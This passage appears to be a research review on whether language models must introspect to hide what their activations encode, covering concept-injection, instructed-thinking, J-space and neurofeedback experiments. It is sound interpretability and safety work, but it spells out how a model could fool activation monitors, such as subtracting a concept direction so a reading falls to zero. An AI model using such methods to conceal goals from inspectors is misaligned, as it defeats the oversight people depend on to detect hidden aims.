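What an alarm would allow a model to do matters more for the prerequisite claim than whether the alarm counts as introspection. An alarm can trigger a response without any self-representation. Suppose a network shrinks any activation longer than 7 to a length of 5. With bread injected, (11, 8) becomes about (4.0, 2.9), and the reading along the bread direction falls from 13 to 4.8. But an activation monitor with a threshold of 2.5 would still go off. Shrinking an activation weakens everything in it equally, so bread stays as prominent relative to the rest, and shrinking the activation enough to keep the monitor from going off would also weaken whatever else the network was using it for.

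To remove only the bread, it would have to subtract the part of the activation that lies along the bread direction:

(11, 8) − 13 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4)

The reading is now 0, and the rest of the activation is intact. This response has to be specific to bread, so an alarm that detects only that something is unusual can't produce it. But it doesn't need second-order representation. An antibody binds to one particular virus without anything in the body representing which virus it is, and training could in principle build an equally specific response into a network's weights. So hiding may require specificity more than self-representation.

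An anomaly detector may also miss a goal that training built into a model, since an always-active goal would be part of the model's usual state. In Transformer's news article *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, Lindsey worries about a model in which one part does something dangerous while another part is unaware of it. The article notes that models that act deceptively often seem unaware that they are doing so. If so, a model can act deceptively despite poor self-knowledge, but this doesn't show that it could also hide the behavior from someone reading its activations.

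The skeptics' arguments therefore offer limited reassurance about safety. Shiller reasonably puts the burden of proof on those who say that models introspect. But anyone who relies for safety on the claim that hiding requires introspective access needs models to lack that access, and messy evidence can't establish that they do. Models already have some introspective access if the term is defined functionally, so the claim offers limited protection. They may have none under the strong definition, but then it is much harder to see why hiding would require it.

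## Whether models can change their activations on request (October 2025 to August 2026)

Even a model with full introspective access to its activations couldn't hide what they encode unless it could change them. Researchers can test whether a model can do this by asking it to think about a concept, or not to, and then reading its activations. The results bear on whether hiding requires introspective access because they could show whether control over activations depends on it.

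### Copying one sentence while thinking about something else

Lindsey asked Claude models to copy a short sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In matched trials, Lindsey told them not to think about the word. Both instructions also told the models to write only the sentence, so a model that complied produced the same text either way. Lindsey then measured the cosine of the angle between the activation at each copied token and the word's concept direction. Unlike the dot product used earlier, the cosine does not depend on the activation's length.

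In every model, the word's signal was stronger when the model was told to think about the word than when it was told not to. In most models, the word was still slightly more prominent than unrelated words when the model was told not to think about it. The gap between the two instructions was typically larger in older, less capable models, although the newest and most capable models had been best at noticing injected concepts.

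Offering the model a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as asking it directly. Mentioning the word in a positive or negative sentence, such as one saying that aquariums do or don't exist, had a much weaker effect or none. So did promising the model a reward, or threatening it with punishment, if the user thought about the word. This last control uses nearly the same words as the offer that worked, so the models were responding to what they were asked to do, not just to a pleasant word near "aquariums".

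In newer models such as Opus 4.1, the signal faded to its baseline by the final layer, which determines the next token. In the Claude 3 models it persisted to the end, which Lindsey compares to an impulse to say the word. The fading could mean that newer models keep the word out of their output. Or they may just be more confident about the next token, so that its representation outweighs everything else. Researchers who later looked for this second effect in open models found no clear relation between when confidence rose and when the signal faded.

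Lindsey's experiment shows that a request can change a model's activations while the text it writes stays the same. This goes beyond the trivial control every model has because its weights determine its activations. The experiment doesn't show how much of a model's internal processing such requests can change.

### The J-space

In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gave a partial answer using the Jacobian lens, which finds a direction for each word in the vocabulary from how a small change in an activation would affect the model's output.

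Suppose that in one context, a small increase in the first of an activation's two numbers raises the score for "bread" by 0.9 times the increase, and the same increase in the second number raises it by 0.7 times. In another context, the effects are 0.3 and 0.9. The averages give the lens its direction for "bread", (0.6, 0.8). In general, the lens uses the matrix

J = average of ∂(final residual stream) / ∂(residual stream at this layer)

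with the average taken over 1,000 prompts and over the effects on current and later tokens. Multiplying J by the model's final matrix gives one direction per vocabulary token. In any single context, the effects would mix the model's general readiness to talk about bread with whatever bread happened to be doing there. Averaging keeps mostly the general readiness.

Only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that can be made by adding together positive amounts of a few of these directions. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in the activations, but the researchers found that it contributes disproportionately to certain kinds of processing.

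One of these is verbal report. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" was prominent in the lens just before the answer. When they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby". To check whether the J-space matters more than other activations, they took concept directions computed by the same kind of subtraction as the one for "bread" and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6% to 7% of the variance. They rescaled both parts to the same size and repeated the exchange with each. Exchanging the J-space parts put the new item among the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainders. The 5% effect disappeared when they kept the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

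Injected concepts gave a similar result. The inside part of a concept produced reports nearly as often as the lens directions themselves, while the remainder produced few reports even when injected at several times the strength.

Instructions can also change the same patterns. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. Partway through "crookedly", the lens's top word was "orange" at a range of layers. When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared and then, at later layers, "seven". None of these words was in the prompt, so the model wasn't just carrying a word forward from its instructions.

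Other activations were much harder to change. In one test, the model read JavaScript code after an instruction to imagine that it was written in Python. The instruction typically raised the name of the imagined property in the lens by several standard deviations. The researchers also used a linear probe that distinguished real Python from other code, after removing the probe's J-space part. The instruction moved the output of this probe, and of similar probes for verb tense, part of speech and capitalization, by no more than about one standard deviation, while text that really had the property moved it by three to six. The model could represent "Python" in the J-space when instructed, but it still processed the code as JavaScript.

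According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude can report patterns in its J-space and change them on request, but it does both less well with patterns outside the J-space. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability work, independently replicated some of the findings on an open model.

This overlap is the best evidence so far that introspective access and control are linked. If they were unrelated, it would be odd for the small part of its activations that a model can describe to also be the part it can most easily change. However, the lens was designed to find directions connected with words, and both instructions and reports consist of words. The J-space may hold verbal content of any kind, with some mechanisms writing to it and others reading from it. A model could then write to the J-space without first checking its contents.

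Gurnee and colleagues identified a small set of attention heads (units within the attention part of a layer) that specialize in relaying J-space content. Disabling them cut the rate at which the model reported an injected concept from 0.54 to 0.09, while disabling random heads at the same layers did not reduce it. Disabling the same heads during the copying task would test more directly whether instructed control relies on the same mechanism as reporting.

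### Measuring control in 25 models

In August 2026, Kowalski and colleagues turned Lindsey's experiment into a benchmark and ran it on 25 open models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. They used 50 sentences and 10 concrete concepts, such as bread, milk and volcanoes, and kept only trials in which the model copied the sentence correctly. They measured the projection (the dot product) instead of the cosine.

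Most of the benchmark's measures use a version of the sensitivity index d′. Here it is the difference between two average readings, divided by how much the reading normally varies from sentence to sentence:

d′ = (average with the instruction − average without it) / standard deviation without it

Suppose the readings for bread are 2, 3 and 4 on three sentences when the prompt doesn't mention bread. The average is 3 and the standard deviation is 1. If asking the model to think about bread raises the average to 9, d′ is (9 − 3) / 1 = 6. If asking it not to think about bread lowers the average to 2.8, the reading has fallen by 0.2 standard deviations. For Gemma 3 27B, the actual rise was 6.08 standard deviations and the actual fall was 0.17. The researchers average over concepts and report the layer with the largest effect, so even a model with no control can score slightly above zero.

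There are six measures in all. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, the model with the highest overall score:

| Measure | What it tests | Result | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engage | Does the reading rise on request? | 13.96 | 0.926 |
| Suppress | Does it fall below its usual level on request? | 0.43 | 0.572 |
| Dial Rank | Do requests for intensity 1, 2, 3 and 4 give readings in that order? | 1.00 | 1.000 |
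| Temporal Control | Does the reading rise in the requested part of the sentence? | 4.82 | 0.849 |
| Coverage | Does it rise even on the type of word where the effect is weakest? | 3.42 | 0.916 |
| Layer Targeting | Does the change concentrate at the requested layer? | 0.027 | 0.503 |

Dial Rank is a rank correlation, and the others are values of d′. The last column puts them all on a scale where 0.5 means no control and 1 means full control. The overall score S multiplies the six rescaled values p₁ to p₆, takes the sixth root and stretches the result so that no control gives 0:

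S = 2 × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆)^(1/6) − 1

For Llama 3.1 8B, the sixth root is 0.769, so S = 2 × 0.769 − 1 = 0.538. This may reflect more control than its position on the scale from 0 to 1 suggests, because a model with full control on four measures and none on either Suppress or Layer Targeting would score only 0.59. For three of the measures, the researchers also defined full control as slightly more than their best model achieved. S is therefore useful for comparing these models but is a poor measure of how much control is possible.

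| Model | Engage | Suppress | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.96 | 0.43 | 0.538 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 8.71 | −0.01 | 0.402 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.08 | 0.17 | 0.351 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 5.52 | −0.30 | 0.268 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.38 | 1.45 | 0.249 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.059 |

Control did not increase with model size, and within most families the newer models scored lower. The two GPT-OSS models, run at low reasoning effort, scored lowest. Kowalski and colleagues consider one possible explanation, that control in recent models now takes forms their measurements miss, such as changes in the J-space. That would fit Gurnee and colleagues' finding that larger Claude models tended to be better at bringing a requested concept into the J-space. A concept direction lies mostly outside the J-space, so a change confined to the part inside would appear at only about a quarter of its size when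 measured along the whole direction (the square root of 6% to 7%). A model could therefore do well by one method and poorly by the other.

Models have only fairly crude control over their activations. Most could raise a concept by roughly the requested degree when the instruction used numbers, but the word "intensely" had inconsistent effects and lowered the reading in one Mistral model. They could place a concept at the beginning, middle or end of a sentence, most reliably at the end. They were poor at starting or stopping at an exact word, and telling them to think about the concept only on punctuation or only on adjectives had essentially no selective effect.

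Thinking about a concept did not make Gemma 3 27B worse at factoring polynomials. Its accuracy fell from 96% to 11% over five levels of difficulty, just as it did without the instruction to think about the concept. The concept's reading was estimated to decline slightly with difficulty, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no change. Interference may be greater when the side task requires calculation. When Claude had to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the answer became prominent in the lens on 95% of trials, but on only 72% when the model also had to concentrate on a concept.

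No model could confine a concept to one layer; the largest effect was 0.054 standard deviations. This test comes closest in the benchmark to requiring knowledge of the encoding, since the instruction names a location in the network. The failure isn't clear evidence that models lack such knowledge, because the architecture makes the task awkward. Whatever one layer adds to the residual stream stays there for later layers unless something removes it. But the same models could raise the activation of the concept "bread" when asked, so raising a concept evidently doesn't require the ability to place it at a chosen layer.

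### Control without checking the result

A simple mechanism could let a model follow these instructions without any introspective access. Lindsey suggests that attention heads carry some trace of earlier words forward to every later token, and that an instruction to think about a word could tag it as worth attending to.

For each new token, an attention head gives every earlier token a score and turns the scores into weights, using the same formula that turns a model's output scores into probabilities at a temperature of 1. Suppose there are 20 earlier tokens, including "bread", and all score 0. Each then gets a weight of 5%. If the instruction to think about bread adds 2 to its score, its weight rises to 28%. If the instruction not to think about it subtracts 2, the weight falls to 0.7%. The head then copies more information about bread in the first case and less in the second into the activations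 of the sentence the model is writing, without anything in the network measuring how much of that information those activations contain.

Control over activations would require introspective access if it worked like a thermostat, which adjusts the heating according to the temperature it measures, but not if it worked like a dimmer switch, which changes a room's brightness without a light sensor.

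In a replication of Lindsey's experiment, researchers tested 14 open models from three families, with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. All of them represented a word more strongly when told to think about it, and there was no clear trend with size. The researchers think an attention tag is the likelier explanation, because models with under a billion parameters are unlikely to have any real awareness of their own processing. However, they did not look for the tag inside the models, and they could have missed a trend because they tested only a few models per family.

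Size is also an imperfect guide to introspective access. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model could often tell which of ten sentences had received an injection, so even quite small models may have some sensitivity to their own activations. The replication makes sophisticated self-monitoring an unlikely explanation, but it can't rule out something more basic.

How control develops during training is better evidence. Kowalski and colleagues tested versions of two Olmo models saved at different stages of training. The score S rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early in pretraining to about 0.38 at the end. After all later training, it was 0.42 for the smaller model and 0.40 for Olmo 3.1 32B. Macar and colleagues had found that Olmo 3.1 32B reported injected concepts accurately only after preference training, one of the last stages. So Olmo 3.1 32B had nearly all of its eventual control before it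 could make such reports accurately. It might still have had access that it couldn't put into words, since it could already locate disturbed sentences at the end of pretraining.

Other results also suggest that models control their activations without checking the outcome. Rivera and Africa trained models to notice injections, but the models did not counteract them. A task can also change the contents of the J-space without any instruction about thinking. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to name the part of speech of a passage's next word, "adjective" appeared in the lens as Claude read the passage. When they asked only for the next word, Claude chose an adjective, but the label did not appear. In the copying experiments, models may be using this ordinary ability to call up whatever a task requires.

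Some evidence on the other side comes from trials in which Claude was told not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The lens also showed "damn" on 82% of these trials and words beginning with "fail" on 93%. Before the model's later training, the rates were 30% and 17%. Neither kind of word ever appeared when Claude was told to think about the concept. Anthropic describes this as Claude seeming to notice that its control has failed.

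That would be a form of introspective access, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The forbidden concept reached the lens's top five on nearly every trial, so there were hardly any successes to compare with the failures. The words could be a reaction to the concept appearing in the activations, or just an association with being told not to think about something. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't distinguished between these explanations. A good test would be to remove the forbidden concept from the activations and see whether "damn" disappeared as well.

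On balance, the tag better explains how models raise a concept on request. It is compatible with the J-space findings, since the tag could explain how content enters the J-space and the lens could show where it ends up. The tag alone doesn't explain how a model solves 3² − 2, but ordinary computation could do that once the problem had been carried forward. If this is right, models can change their activations to some extent without needing to read them. That weakens one intuition behind the claim that models need introspective access to hide what their activations encode, though raising a concept is not the same as hiding it.

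### Keeping a concept low and hiding one in use

A model doesn't need to represent bread to copy a sentence about a crowded bus. When the benchmark's models complied with an instruction not to think about bread, the reading was usually close to its level in prompts that never mentioned bread. In the worked example, it went from 3 to 2.8. Hiding a concept in use would be different. For example, writing a bread recipe might put the reading at 9, and the model would have to bring it down to 3 without making the recipe worse. Neither Lindsey's experiment nor the benchmark tests this.

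The benchmark doesn't show that the instruction lowers a concept's reading. Its baseline prompts leave out the concept, and it has no trials that mention a concept such as bread without saying what to do about it. If a bare mention barely moves the average reading, a model could match the baseline by doing nothing. Gemma 4 31B is a partial exception, since it pushed concepts 1.45 standard deviations below their usual level. But that level was measured on concepts with no role in the task, and the same model could hardly raise concepts above it.

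The J-space experiments do include trials that mention a concept without any instruction about it. The concept appeared in the lens on most of these trials, and adding an instruction not to think about it left the rate about the same. An instruction to ignore the concept as irrelevant brought the rate well below that of a bare mention in every model. So models can suppress a concept to some extent, but again the concept was one they had no use for.

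These results seem to conflict with the benchmark, where telling the model not to think about a concept lowered the reading to roughly its level when the concept was never mentioned. Part of the difference is in the scoring. The lens experiments counted a trial if the concept ranked first at any layer and any token, whereas Kowalski and colleagues averaged over the whole sentence, so a brief appearance would hardly affect their score. The choice between cosine and projection also matters. In the later layers of Gemma 3 27B, the cosine stayed above its baseline after an instruction not to think about the concept, but the activations became shorter. The concept can therefore take up a larger share of the activation while its projection stays the same. For example, an activation of length 10 with a cosine of 0.3 has a projection of 3, and so does one of length 8 with a cosine of 0.375.

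A lower reading along one direction also doesn't mean that the information is gone. A model told to avoid bread may need to keep track of what it is avoiding, perhaps in a form quite unlike its representation of bread as a topic. Gurnee and colleagues found something similar when they gave Claude a sentence that implied France without naming it and asked for a country the sentence was not describing. Removing the France direction from the earlier layers of the J-space made Claude about five times as likely to answer "France" by mistake, but hardly affected its ability to name France when asked to. Claude needed to represent France internally to avoid giving it as the answer. A model keeping a goal out of its text might likewise have to keep that goal active where an inspector could find it.

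Removing a concept that a model is using can also make it fail at its task. To complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Claude represents "spider" in the J-space without writing the word. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the ant direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. If the model reduced its own representation of "spider", it would presumably get the answer wrong too, unless it could do the same reasoning elsewhere.

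Some processing happens outside the J-space. Claude can break lines of text at the right width, which requires tracking their length, but no numbers appear in the lens when it does this. Swapping the lens directions that correspond to numbers doesn't change where the lines break. When asked for the line's length, Claude brings the number into the J-space, where the lens can read it, so the lens missed the length earlier, but Claude wasn't deliberately hiding it.

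These results suggest that instructions can keep activation monitors from reliably detecting a harmless concept that a model doesn't need for a simple task. But when two models were engaged in deception, an attempt to get them to mask it failed.

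## Whether models can learn to shift their activations from a score (May 2025 to October 2026)

An instruction to think about bread specifies what the model should represent, while a score gives it much less information. A researcher could compute a number from a model's activations, show the model only that number after each answer, and ask it to make the next one higher. The model would have to work out for itself what raises the number. If it succeeds, it can change a measurement of its activations without being told what is being measured, which would count against some versions of the prerequisite claim.

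### Neurofeedback in people

The method comes from neuroscience. In decoded neurofeedback, as Aoki and colleagues describe it, a participant tries to make a circle on a screen as large as possible. The circle's size depends on a classifier that researchers trained on brain activity, for example to predict how much someone likes a face. Nobody tells the participant what the classifier measures.

In *Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance*, ten participants trained for two days toward high confidence and two days toward low confidence. The researchers told them only to change their brain activity so that a disc grew, and paid them according to its size. The training changed the participants' confidence in their judgments but not their accuracy. *Neurofeedback*, a review of the method's potential for abuse, describes a study in which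 some participants learned to change the brain patterns that earned rewards without knowing that they were being trained. They believed they were taking part in research on rewards.

Patel, Katz and colleagues (2021) found in *Volitional control of individual neurons in the human brain* that people can also learn to control the firing of single neurons, although presumably nobody can feel what one neuron is doing.

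Trial and error could explain how this is possible. In the two-number example, an activation of (5, 0) has a reading of 3.0 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Adding (0, 1) raises the reading to 3.8, so the learner keeps that change. Then subtracting (1, 0) lowers it to 3.2, so the learner drops that change. The learner never discovers the direction, since it needs only the score and some way of repeating a change that worked.

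Psychologists once held that people can voluntarily control a bodily response only if they are aware of it, which is much like the prerequisite claim. *Delineating implicit and explicit processes in neurofeedback learning* (Muñoz-Moldes and Cleeremans, 2020) reviews this "awareness theory". The theory predicts that people who are better at detecting a response will also be better at controlling it, but studies have not always found this. People who succeed at neurofeedback also describe very different strategies, and they sometimes do better when they ignore the strategy researchers suggested.

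Muñoz-Moldes and Cleeremans nonetheless warn against concluding that awareness plays no part. Most supposedly implicit experiments still tell people to try to raise a signal. In *Manipulating motor performance and memory through real-time fMRI neurofeedback*, deliberate strategies helped people learn a great deal but could not fully explain the results. *Mechanisms of brain self-regulation* describes a hypothesis that people need to perceive a brain signal and be able to influence it, but notes that few studies have tested this. About a third of people never gain significant control of the signal, according to Kober, Witte and colleagues (2013) in *Learning to modulate one's own brain activity*.

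The human evidence therefore suggests that people can control their brain activity without knowing how the brain encodes something or what the researcher's tool measures. It doesn't show that they could do so without any awareness of their own thoughts.

### Learning from labeled sentences

Ji-An and colleagues adapted neurofeedback to language models in May 2025, using sentences about moral and immoral behavior. For each sentence, they averaged the model's activations at one layer over all tokens and projected the average onto a chosen direction. They labeled the sentence 1 if the projection was above the median and 0 otherwise. For example, if the median were 3, a sentence with an average activation of (4, 3) would have a projection of 4.8 onto the direction (0.6, 0.8) and be labeled 1.

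They then showed the model up to 256 labeled sentences, told it that the labels were scores of its "brain" activation, and gave it one of three tasks:

- predict the label of a new sentence;
- write a new sentence that would get a given label;
- shift its activations toward a given label during a sentence that the researchers had chosen.

One direction at each layer came from a linear probe for morality. The others were principal components, the directions along which activations vary most from sentence to sentence, ranked from most variation to least.

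The models, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, got better at predicting labels as they saw more examples. They did best with the morality direction and worst with components that varied little. When they wrote their own sentences, their activations moved toward the requested label, generally further in larger models and at later layers. When the researchers chose the sentence, the effect was much smaller, and close to zero at early layers, but still present.

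Ji-An and colleagues also checked whether a prompt moved the direction it was about more than it moved other directions. It did for the components they tried up to the 32nd, but not from the 128th on. They concluded that models can selectively control somewhere between 32 and 128 dimensions of a space with thousands. Control was imprecise even within that range, since labels based on one of the high-variance components often moved that component less than labels based on other directions did.

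In February 2026, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues tried a more complicated measure in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. They gave models false information, such as that the capital of France is New York, and then asked them questions. To measure how strongly a model represented "Paris" while it reasoned, they copied its activations into a separate run in which it completed the phrase "Sure, I'll tell you about", and counted how often the result mentioned Paris. They sorted these scores into low, medium and high, showed the model 30 examples, and asked it to predict the category of its own score on new questions. Accuracy ranged from 34% to 54% across models and tasks, compared with 33% for guessing.

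They also injected a representation of the false answer without changing the text of the question. Gemma 3 27B then predicted a high score for the false answer 47% of the time, up from 17%. Since the text was the same, they took this as evidence that the model was monitoring its own state.

### Predicting the labels from the text alone

A label computed from activations may still be easy to guess from the text. For example, a sentence about telling a crying baby that you hate her will probably score as immoral along a morality direction, and a model can predict that score by understanding the sentence. Singh and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways.

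They first shuffled the moral and immoral labels before training the probe, so the direction it defined in the model's activations no longer had anything to do with morality. The model's accuracy at predicting labels from this direction fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label. For the first principal component, they instead trained classifiers on the model's layer-0 representations, which encode the words but none of the later processing. These classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the model did.

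Classifiers also did well on the measure that Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had used. They saw only the initial representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and nothing else from the question. These are the results on a test set with equal numbers of low, medium and high scores:

| Score to predict | Model | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, true answer | 47% | 49% |
| Llama 3 70B, false answer | 39% | 51% |
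| Gemma 3 27B, true answer | 45% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B, false answer | 41% | 50% |

The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the classifiers learned from about 450 questions and the models from only 30. It still shows that the names contain enough information to do the task at this level. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers rely on something as simple as how common a name is. They also argue that the injection result doesn't require the model to monitor anything. If the model works out its prediction from its representations of the names, changing one of those representations will change the prediction.

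The reanalysis establishes that success at these prediction tasks is not evidence of introspective access. It doesn't show that the models lacked access to their activations, because a model could have access and also be able to guess from the text. The failure with shuffled labels is stronger evidence that they lacked it, but a model with limited access might fail there too, since Ji-An and colleagues had already found that some directions were much harder to predict than others.

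Singh and colleagues extend the point to the control tasks. A model that can tell which kind of sentence gets a 1 can write another sentence of that kind, and its activations will shift as a result. This requires only control over what it writes, which models were already known to have.

### Fixing the sentence

Aoki and colleagues argue that this objection also applies to Ji-An and colleagues' third task, even though the researchers chose the sentence. A model that sees kind sentences labeled 1, and has to imitate that label, will probably prepare to write something kind. The researchers then replace its answer with their own sentence, but its activations may still reflect the answer it was preparing.

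This is a good objection to the claim that the model had privileged access to its activations. It matters less to the claim that a model needs such access to hide what its activations encode, and may even help to refute it. On Aoki and colleagues' account, the model moved its activations toward the requested label by planning a different sentence, while the visible sentence stayed the same. It needed no information about its activations to do this.

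In September 2026, Aoki and colleagues published a stricter test. They told a model to maximize a score while repeating one sentence on every turn, but did not tell it how they computed the score. After each of 50 turns, they averaged the model's activations over the sentence, applied a probe for sentiment, morality or truth, and showed the model the result on a scale from 0 to 100. Some sessions rewarded a high reading, some rewarded a low one, and the rest showed random scores. The model had no examples to imitate and could not choose what to write, so if it reliably moved the reading in the rewarded direction, it would have to be changing its activations.

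Aoki and colleagues tested two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen3 models at five layers each. At the middle layer, the sentiment readings rose over the session whichever kind of score the models saw, so the rise alone was not evidence of control. To test for control, they compared sessions that rewarded high readings with sessions that rewarded low ones, using both the probes and the models' own judgments of the sentence, such as whether it was positive or negative. The difference was significant and in the rewarded direction in 45 of 120 comparisons, far more than chance would produce. But 24 of the 45 involved sentiment, and 19 came from Qwen3-8B alone. The larger Qwen3-32B had only 6.

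The effects were also small, with standardized differences below 0.5 in every case. If the readings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.5 means that a randomly chosen session that rewarded high readings would have a higher reading than a randomly chosen session that rewarded low ones only 64% of the time.

Some of this could have happened without anything like control. Suppose a neutral sentence has a reading of 60 for positivity. The model gets a score of 60 in a session that rewards positivity and 40 in one that rewards negativity. If a better score makes the model's activations slightly more positive, as good news might, the readings from the two sessions will drift apart just as they would if the model were controlling them. That would fit with the results being concentrated in sentiment, but the experiment can't confirm it.

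Aoki and colleagues conclude that models do not show reliable control under these conditions, but note that a model's failure on their task doesn't rule out the ability. Their experiment also did not directly show that imitation explained the earlier results, because it changed several things at once, including the kind of feedback and the number of attempts.

### Separating skill at writing from control

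In October 2026, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, set out to separate these explanations. They consider three ways in which a model might move a score computed from its activations:

- **Learning from the conversation.** The model notices which sentences get high or low scores and writes more of the right kind. This takes no access to its activations.
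- **Consulting its activations.** The model uses information about its own activations to choose its sentences.
- **Changing its processing.** The model alters how it processes a sentence, regardless of who wrote it.

To test whether a model uses access to its own activations or only learns from the conversation, the researchers split the task between two models. One model, the writer, produces the sentences and sees the scores. The other, the subject, reads the same conversation, and the researchers compute the scores from its activations. An outside writer can learn from the conversation but has no direct access to the subject's activations. So if a model can shift its own scores further than an equally skilled outside writer can, it is probably using access to its activations.

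The test would be too easy if the scores had an obvious meaning, so most of the 42 measures, or readouts, have no clear relation to the text:

| Kind of readout | Number | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Concept probes | 6 | Sentiment, morality or truth |
| Principal component directions | 12 | Random directions among the 20th to 3,000th components |
| Encoder residuals | 12 | Directions in the part of the activations that a separate language model cannot reconstruct from the words |
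| Trajectories | 12 | How the activations change from token to token |

One of the trajectory readouts measures how sharply the activations turn. If they went from (0, 0) to (5, 0) to (5, 5) over three tokens, the turn would be 90 degrees. The researchers put every readout on a scale where the median sentence scores 50 and nearly all ordinary sentences fall within a range of 100 points. It was hard to tell from the text what a score meant. In one session, a sentence about subcontractors scored 61, one about the secrets of an ancient library scored 78, and one about a mysterious glowing artifact scored 21.

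Scores can also drift as a conversation grows longer, so the researchers compared every real session with control sessions that displayed random numbers. For each instruction, they calculated

effect = average readout with real scores − average readout with random scores

and then took the objective difference:

objective difference = effect when told to raise − effect when told to lower

Here is an example with made-up numbers:

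| Instruction | Readout with real scores | Readout with random scores | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the score | 58 | 55 | 3 |
| Lower the score | 54 | 53 | 1 |

The objective difference is 3 − 1 = 2 points. The readout started at 50 and rose in all four cases, so a researcher who looked only at the top left number might credit the model with a gain of 8, even though most of that gain is unrelated to the instruction. The example also shows that the objective difference can be positive when the model fails to lower its score as told.

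Five models took turns as writer and subject, in all 25 combinations, over 168,000 sessions of 20 turns each. Gemma 4 31B moved its own scores an average of 24 points in the requested direction, Qwen3.5-27B moved its own by 11, and the other three barely moved theirs. But Gemma and Qwen moved the other models' scores by about as much as their own.

To compare them fairly, the researchers predicted each model's effect on itself from its results with other models, by adding the average effect over all pairs, the writer's skill and the subject's responsiveness. For instance, if the average was 7, Gemma's skill added 15 and its responsiveness added 1, the prediction would be 23, and an actual effect of 24 would leave an excess of 1. No model's excess was significantly above zero. The comparison therefore provides no evidence that any model consulted its activations, though it assumes that skill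 and responsiveness add up, and with five models it could miss a small advantage.

A change in how Gemma processed sentences can't explain most of its 24 points either. Such a change should have moved Gemma's scores whichever model wrote the sentences, but the scores did not move when Mistral or OLMo wrote them. At least part of the effect therefore came from Gemma learning which sentences scored well, even though the readouts seemed to have little to do with the text.

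### Small effects without a choice of words

The researchers then took away the choice of sentence. They placed the same sentence in the model's reply on each of 30 turns, so the model generated nothing and could only change its processing. Of ten models with 9 to 32 billion parameters, three moved their readouts in the requested direction:

| Model | Objective difference after 30 turns |
|---|---|
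| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.8 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1.1 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.4 points |
| Each of the other seven | Within 0.2 points of zero |

These effects are tiny. The objective difference combines two instructions, so 1.8 points is about 0.9 per instruction, compared with 11 for the same Qwen model when it could write freely. Gemma had been the best by a wide margin when writing freely but was the weakest of the three here, which suggests that the two tasks require different abilities. In separate tests with activation monitors, no model on average lowered the monitors' scores as instructed, though one raised them slightly.

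Still, the effects are harder to dismiss than those in the earlier experiments, because the models had no sentences to choose and no examples to imitate. An effect of good news is also a less likely explanation, since it's not obvious why good news would push dozens of mostly arbitrary readouts in the requested direction. Baldelli and colleagues can't rule out that random scores affect a model differently under the two instructions, so they trust only effects that last over many turns and remain after averaging over the readouts.

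They don't try to settle whether this control is introspection. The scores reach the model as text, and nobody has yet traced how those scores change its activations during the sentence. If the models worked by trial and error, they would have needed some trace of what they had done differently on the turns that scored well. Because the text was the same every time, that trace could only be in their activations, so this would be a basic kind of introspective access. But the effect in the Qwen models appeared within the first few turns, when they had seen very few scores, so they may have been reacting to the numbers in a simpler way.

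### Whether knowing the measurement helps

Baldelli and colleagues ran every session both with and without a description of the readout. When the sentence was fixed, the description made no difference to the two Qwen models that had shown control. Gemma's last-turn effect was visible only in sessions with the description. The other seven models showed no control on average.

Telling models what the score measured helped less than it should have if ignorance was what kept them from shifting their activations. This suggests that they lacked some ability to act on the information. Similarly, most people can't wiggle their ears, and telling them which muscles are responsible doesn't usually help. In Kowalski and colleagues' terms, the models would be limited by write access. Their weak control would then not be evidence that control depends on read access, because they had an outside reading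 of their activations on every turn and still could do little with it.

However, the descriptions were a poor substitute for knowing the encoding. Only the descriptions of the six concept probes named something a model could think about, such as positive sentiment. The others typically mentioned a fixed direction beyond the first 1,000 principal components, which even an interpretability researcher couldn't use without the numbers that define it. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a model that knew the exact direction could shift its activations along it.

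A model can't learn the direction quickly from the scores. In a space with n dimensions, a random change typically has a cosine of about 1/√n with any given direction. With 2,500 dimensions, that is 1/50, so only about 2% of a random change would show up in the score. A model that tried changes at random would make little progress in 30 turns.

Knowing a concept seems to help a model change its activations more than a technical description of the readout does. Asking a model to think about bread, without giving it a score or description, often shifts the reading much further, and a model can learn what bread is from ordinary text.

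The experiments also gave models much less opportunity to learn than people get. Ji-An and colleagues point out that human neurofeedback usually takes hours or days, long enough for lasting changes in the connections between neurons. They compare these to changes in a model's weights, which stayed fixed in all of these experiments. The models that had to repeat a sentence also saw at most 50 scores. Their weak results are little evidence of what a model could learn to do to its activations during training.

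## What weak introspection does and does not show about hiding a goal

Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named about one injected concept in five, and most other models did worse without special prompts or training. A developer might find this reassuring and reason as follows:

1. To hide a goal, a model has to identify what its activations encode.
2. Models usually fail to identify what their activations encode.
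3. So models will usually fail to hide a goal.

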